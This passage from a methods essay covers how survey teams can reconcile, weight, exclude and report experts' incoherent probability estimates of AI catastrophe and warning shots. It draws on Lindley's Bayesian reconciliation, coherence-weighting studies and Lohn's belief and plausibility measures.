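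The team needs a way to estimate these errors. Lindley and colleagues asked a man for the probabilities that he would die of cancer, heart disease, a stroke, another natural cause or an unnatural one. His answers added up to only 83%, perhaps, they thought, because the subject was unpleasant. Equal weights would add 3.4 points to each answer. They also asked him for a range around each answer and took a wider range to mean a larger error, so the answers with the widest ranges moved most. A warning-shot survey could do the same by adding one question per estimate.

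The 11.8% assumes that the errors in the two figures are independent. If they have a correlation of 0.5, the combined estimate is 12.1%, but its typical error rises from 3.2 points to 3.9. Lindley and colleagues found the same pattern in an example about an energy crisis. Someone gives the crisis a 70% chance overall, 50% if new solar technology arrives and 80% if it doesn't, and gives the technology a 50% chance of arriving. The reconciled figure is 67% with or without correlated errors. Its precision (one divided by the squared error) is three times that of the original 70% if the errors are independent, but only one and a half times if they have correlations of 0.5.

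Independence is least believable when a warning shot is unlikely. If an expert gives P(W) as 2%, the questions about P(C) and P(C|¬W) are nearly the same, so the second answer mostly repeats the first. The formula would still treat the answers as independent and put the typical error at 3.5 points instead of 5.

No weighting can remove an error that all the answers share, because the error shifts the stated and calculated figures together, and so shifts any average of them.

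### What the expert believes and what is true

Least squares and reliability weighting are simple cases of the Bayesian method that Lindley and colleagues set out. They imagine a person whose stated answers, q, are imperfect readings of underlying coherent beliefs, which they call π. A second, coherent person, the investigator, treats the stated answers as data. The investigator may be someone else or the expert in a more careful mood. In what they call the internal approach, the investigator estimates the expert's underlying beliefs with Bayes' rule:

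P(π | q) ∝ P(q | π) × P(π)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(π) is what the investigator thought about the expert's beliefs beforehand. P(q | π) describes how far the expert's answers tend to differ from those beliefs. If the errors follow a bell curve and the investigator had no strong prior opinion, the result is approximately the weighted least-squares estimate.

The bell curve makes very large errors almost impossible, so one typing mistake can shift the other answers a long way. *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions*, which is about combining several people's estimates of a quantity, recommends t-distributions instead, since they allow for an occasional very large error. If a residual is very large, a team using t-distributions would lean toward treating one answer as wrong, whereas least squares would spread the discrepancy across the answers.

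In the external approach, an investigator estimates how likely the event is, given what the expert said. Lindley and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who always says 60% before rainy days and 40% before dry ones. Anyone who knows this can be certain of rain on hearing 60%. In another example, someone gives 60% for an event and 30% for its opposite. The internal approach gives 65% as the estimate of the person's real belief. But an investigator who started at 50% and thinks the person is a good judge would move to 77%, because a good judge is more likely to give such answers when the event will happen.

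Applying this to AI catastrophe requires knowing how differently experts answer in worlds heading for catastrophe and in worlds that aren't. An investigator who starts at 5% and thinks answers like the invented expert's are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe should move to 9.5%. One who thinks experts would say much the same in either world should stay at 5%. An investigator can check a weather forecaster's record to answer such a question, but AI experts have no comparable record. A survey team can therefore use the internal approach to estimate what an expert believes, and should describe the 11.8% as an estimate of that belief, not as a better estimate of the danger.

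Lindley and colleagues anticipate the objection that it is odd to admit that people are incoherent and then assume a perfectly coherent investigator. They reply that the process has to stop somewhere, and that a fallible person with pencil and paper can often find and fix their own inconsistencies. They accept that a team could often just ask people to resolve conflicts as they see fit, but they think a formal model has the advantage of showing what information a good resolution needs, such as how reliable each answer is.

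### Giving coherent experts more weight

With a whole panel, the team can use coherence to judge how much to trust each member. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), by Predd and colleagues, deals with combining forecasts from experts who contradict themselves or skip questions. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, reports that giving more coherent forecasters more weight made the study's group forecasts of sports and economic events more accurate. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011) tested coherence weighting on nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. Weighting improved accuracy significantly compared with making the answers coherent and counting everyone equally.

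Karvetski and colleagues ran a smaller and more controlled test in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), and Collins and colleagues later reanalyzed the data. Fifty-eight psychology students judged the probability of four related statements on each of 60 topics. For example, they judged whether the first man on the moon was Neil Armstrong, was not Armstrong, was Buzz Aldrin, or was one of the two. The probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin should add up to the probability that it was one of the two. One group of students saw all four statements on a topic together, and the other saw them separated by statements on every other topic.

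Collins and colleagues measured each student's incoherence as the straight-line distance, ι, between the stated answers and the nearest coherent set. They tried several rules for turning distance into weight. One is the exponential rule e^(−βι), in which a larger β lowers the weight more for the same distance. For the invented expert, ι is about 0.025, so the weight is 0.98 if β is 1, 0.78 if β is 10 and 0.08 if β is 100.

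Weighting reduced the average error by at most 21.4% compared with counting everyone equally. Both versions used answers already adjusted to be coherent, so this reduction was on top of any gain from the adjustment. The 21.4% figure came from favorable conditions, with the harshest weighting and simulated panels of 100 that the researchers built by drawing repeatedly from about 30 students.

Weighting worked better when the related statements were far apart. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will coherently answer 100%, 0% and 100% whenever the questions come, but someone who is guessing has to remember earlier guesses to stay consistent. Coherence in this test was therefore a much better sign of knowing the answer than of general ability. Collins and colleagues also weighted students by their coherence on the *other* topics, and found small and inconsistent gains with separated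 statements and almost none with grouped ones. Harsh weighting could also backfire by giving great influence to students who were coherent, certain and wrong.

They also reanalyzed experiments in which 2,858 people were given some facts about the genes of two turtle species and had to work out others. The correct answers followed from Bayes' theorem, so coherent reasoning led directly to accurate answers. Weighting helped again, but very harsh weighting became less accurate in large groups.

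Neither explanation applies well to AI catastrophe. Nobody knows the answer the way some students knew about Armstrong, and it can't be calculated from given facts. An expert can be perfectly coherent by repeating their unconditional estimate for both conditional ones. Collins and colleagues mention that superforecasters do better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence, which is some reason to expect a link between coherence and accuracy on ordinary forecasting questions. But no study can yet show that link for a question that hasn't been resolved and may never be.

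Weighting by incoherence in percentage points also favors skeptics automatically. The skeptic whose answers implied 0.37% instead of 0.1% has an ι of only 0.002, because all of their catastrophe estimates are tiny. With β at 100, that skeptic gets a weight of 0.81 and the invented expert gets 0.08. Their adjusted headline figures are 0.28% and 12.0%, so a panel of these two would average 6.1% with equal weights but 1.4% with coherence weights. In log-odds, the skeptic's answers are about four times as far from coherence as the invented expert's, so the same rule would favor the invented expert. The choice of scale could therefore greatly change a team's headline result.

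Weighting also doesn't correct mistakes that most of the panel shares. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, shows that a group of dependent experts is no more informative than an equal number of independent ones. If every pair of experts in a panel of 22 had errors with a correlation of 0.3, the panel's average would be about as precise as that of three independent experts.

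### Leaving answers out

Excluding conflicting answers is the simplest option, and it's reasonable when an answer is clearly a slip, such as 250% or a figure in the wrong box, and the expert can't be reached. When used as a general rule, however, exclusion removes some kinds of expert more often than others.

In a three-question survey, answers usually conflict because P(W) times P(C|W) exceeds P(C), so excluding conflicting answers mostly removes people who expect a warning shot to raise their estimate. Suppose ten skeptics all give 0.1% for P(C) and 30% for P(W). Five say that a warning shot would leave their estimate at 0.1%, and five say that it would raise it to 1%. The second group's answers conflict, because 30% of 1% is 0.3%, which is more than their P(C) of 0.1%. Excluding them cuts the average P(C|W) from 0.55% to 0.1%, and readers would conclude that none of these skeptics would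 react to a warning shot.

A four-question survey needs a cutoff for incoherence, because almost nobody satisfies the equation exactly. A cutoff of 3 percentage points would remove the invented expert and keep the skeptic with the 0.37%, while a cutoff of 1 in log-odds would do the opposite. With the errors assumed earlier, the 3-point cutoff would also exclude nearly two-thirds of experts whose underlying beliefs are perfectly coherent.

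Readers can judge these choices only if the team publishes the residuals, including those of excluded experts and those from before any revision. Large residuals on one question may point to confusing wording. Mostly positive residuals may mean that people overestimate the danger after a warning shot, or that their headline figures are too low. In a small panel, unusual answers might identify someone, but the team can still publish the spread of residuals for each question.

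### Are the numbers worth reconciling?

Some critics would reject these probabilities before trying to reconcile them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter only with similar past cases, a trusted model, or personal judgment. They say that human extinction by AI has no past cases that are similar enough, and that there is no trusted model of AI like the physics used for asteroid impacts. That leaves personal judgment, which they describe as guesswork mistaken for measurement.

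They argue that a good record on other questions doesn't help, because ordinary scoring barely detects exaggeration of rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who does too but never goes below 1%. Being 95% sure that the first would score better would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score. Averaging many forecasters doesn't solve the problem if they share the same biases. Governments that restrict people's freedom also owe them an explanation, which a number alone doesn't provide.

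Most of this criticism is correct about the 11.8% figure. Reconciling two guesses doesn't provide the missing evidence, and a team that reports the result to a decimal place without its assumptions invites the misuse that Narayanan and Kapoor fear. But the check needs no past cases, theory or track record, because it compares an expert's answers with one another. A large residual is a reason to trust the headline figure less, so critics of these forecasts should want surveys to publish residuals.

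Ignoring the numbers doesn't remove the need for judgment either. One reader of the essay replied that someone who can't estimate the risk also can't be confident that restricting AI would make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates. An expert who says 10% but whose other answers imply 13.1% has given a small range, and a policy worthwhile at only one of those figures isn't robust even to that expert's uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, which a team can learn by asking for reasons along with a revised estimate.

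### Reporting belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes two different numbers, "belief" and "plausibility". Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so your belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Two sides are blank, so at most four can have a star, and the plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. The gap between the two numbers is ignorance. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, based on the sides you have seen.

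Lohn suggests splitting an expert's view into three parts that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first part divided by the sum of the first two. The first part is also called the belief, and adding ignorance to it gives the plausibility. One expert's 10% estimate could come from parts of 0.1, 0.9 and 0, which give a belief and a plausibility of 10%. Another's could come from 0.01, 0.09 and 0.9, which give a belief of 1% and a plausibility of 91%. A policymaker might respond very differently to these two experts. Lohn shows that even FRI's skeptics and concerned participants, whose probabilities differed by a factor of 250, could have had the same belief in catastrophe and differed only in their certainty that it won't happen and their ignorance.

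The distinction is useful, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between 10% and 13.1%. A range from 1% to 91% contains both figures, so an expert who gave only the range would appear consistent. Wider ranges make contradictions harder to find. Lohn also warns that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on a probability, so a team can't simply put them into the law of total probability.

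Dempster's rule, one of the methods Lohn describes for combining answers, is meant for independent pieces of evidence. If the team applied it to the invented expert's 10% and 13.1%, assigning nothing to ignorance, the result would be 1.6%, because the rule would count the expert's doubts about catastrophe twice. For people who have read the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which gives 11.5%. He acknowledges that the variety of rules and their sometimes strange results are a serious shortcoming. He also concedes that experts may be less accurate with belief and plausibility than with probabilities, which they have more practice giving.

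Lohn wants surveys to keep asking for probabilities and to add two questions, one about how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and one about how strong the evidence is against it. In a warning-shot survey, the answers could help an expert identify which of their estimates they trust least.

### A procedure for surveys

A team could combine these options as follows:

1. Before the survey, fix the definitions, the deadlines and the rule for excluding answers. Ask the headline and conditional questions in separate parts of the survey, with a range and a short reason for each answer.
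2. Calculate each expert's residual in percentage points and in log-odds, and compare it with the error that the expert's own ranges suggest.
3. Return the sets with large residuals, along with some coherent sets for comparison. Check how the expert read the questions, ask for the least trusted answer and a fresh estimate of it, and only then show the implied values.
4. If a conflict remains and a decision requires one figure, combine the answers according to their reliability. Use log-odds when the probabilities are very small, and show how the result changes if the errors are correlated.
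5. Count all experts equally in the main result. Report coherence-weighted results separately, on both scales.
6. Exclude only clear slips, and give the results with and without them.
7. Publish the original answers, the revisions and the residuals, or their spread if the panel is small. For the invented expert, the record would show 10% as stated, 13.1% as implied and 11.8% as the team's own calculation.
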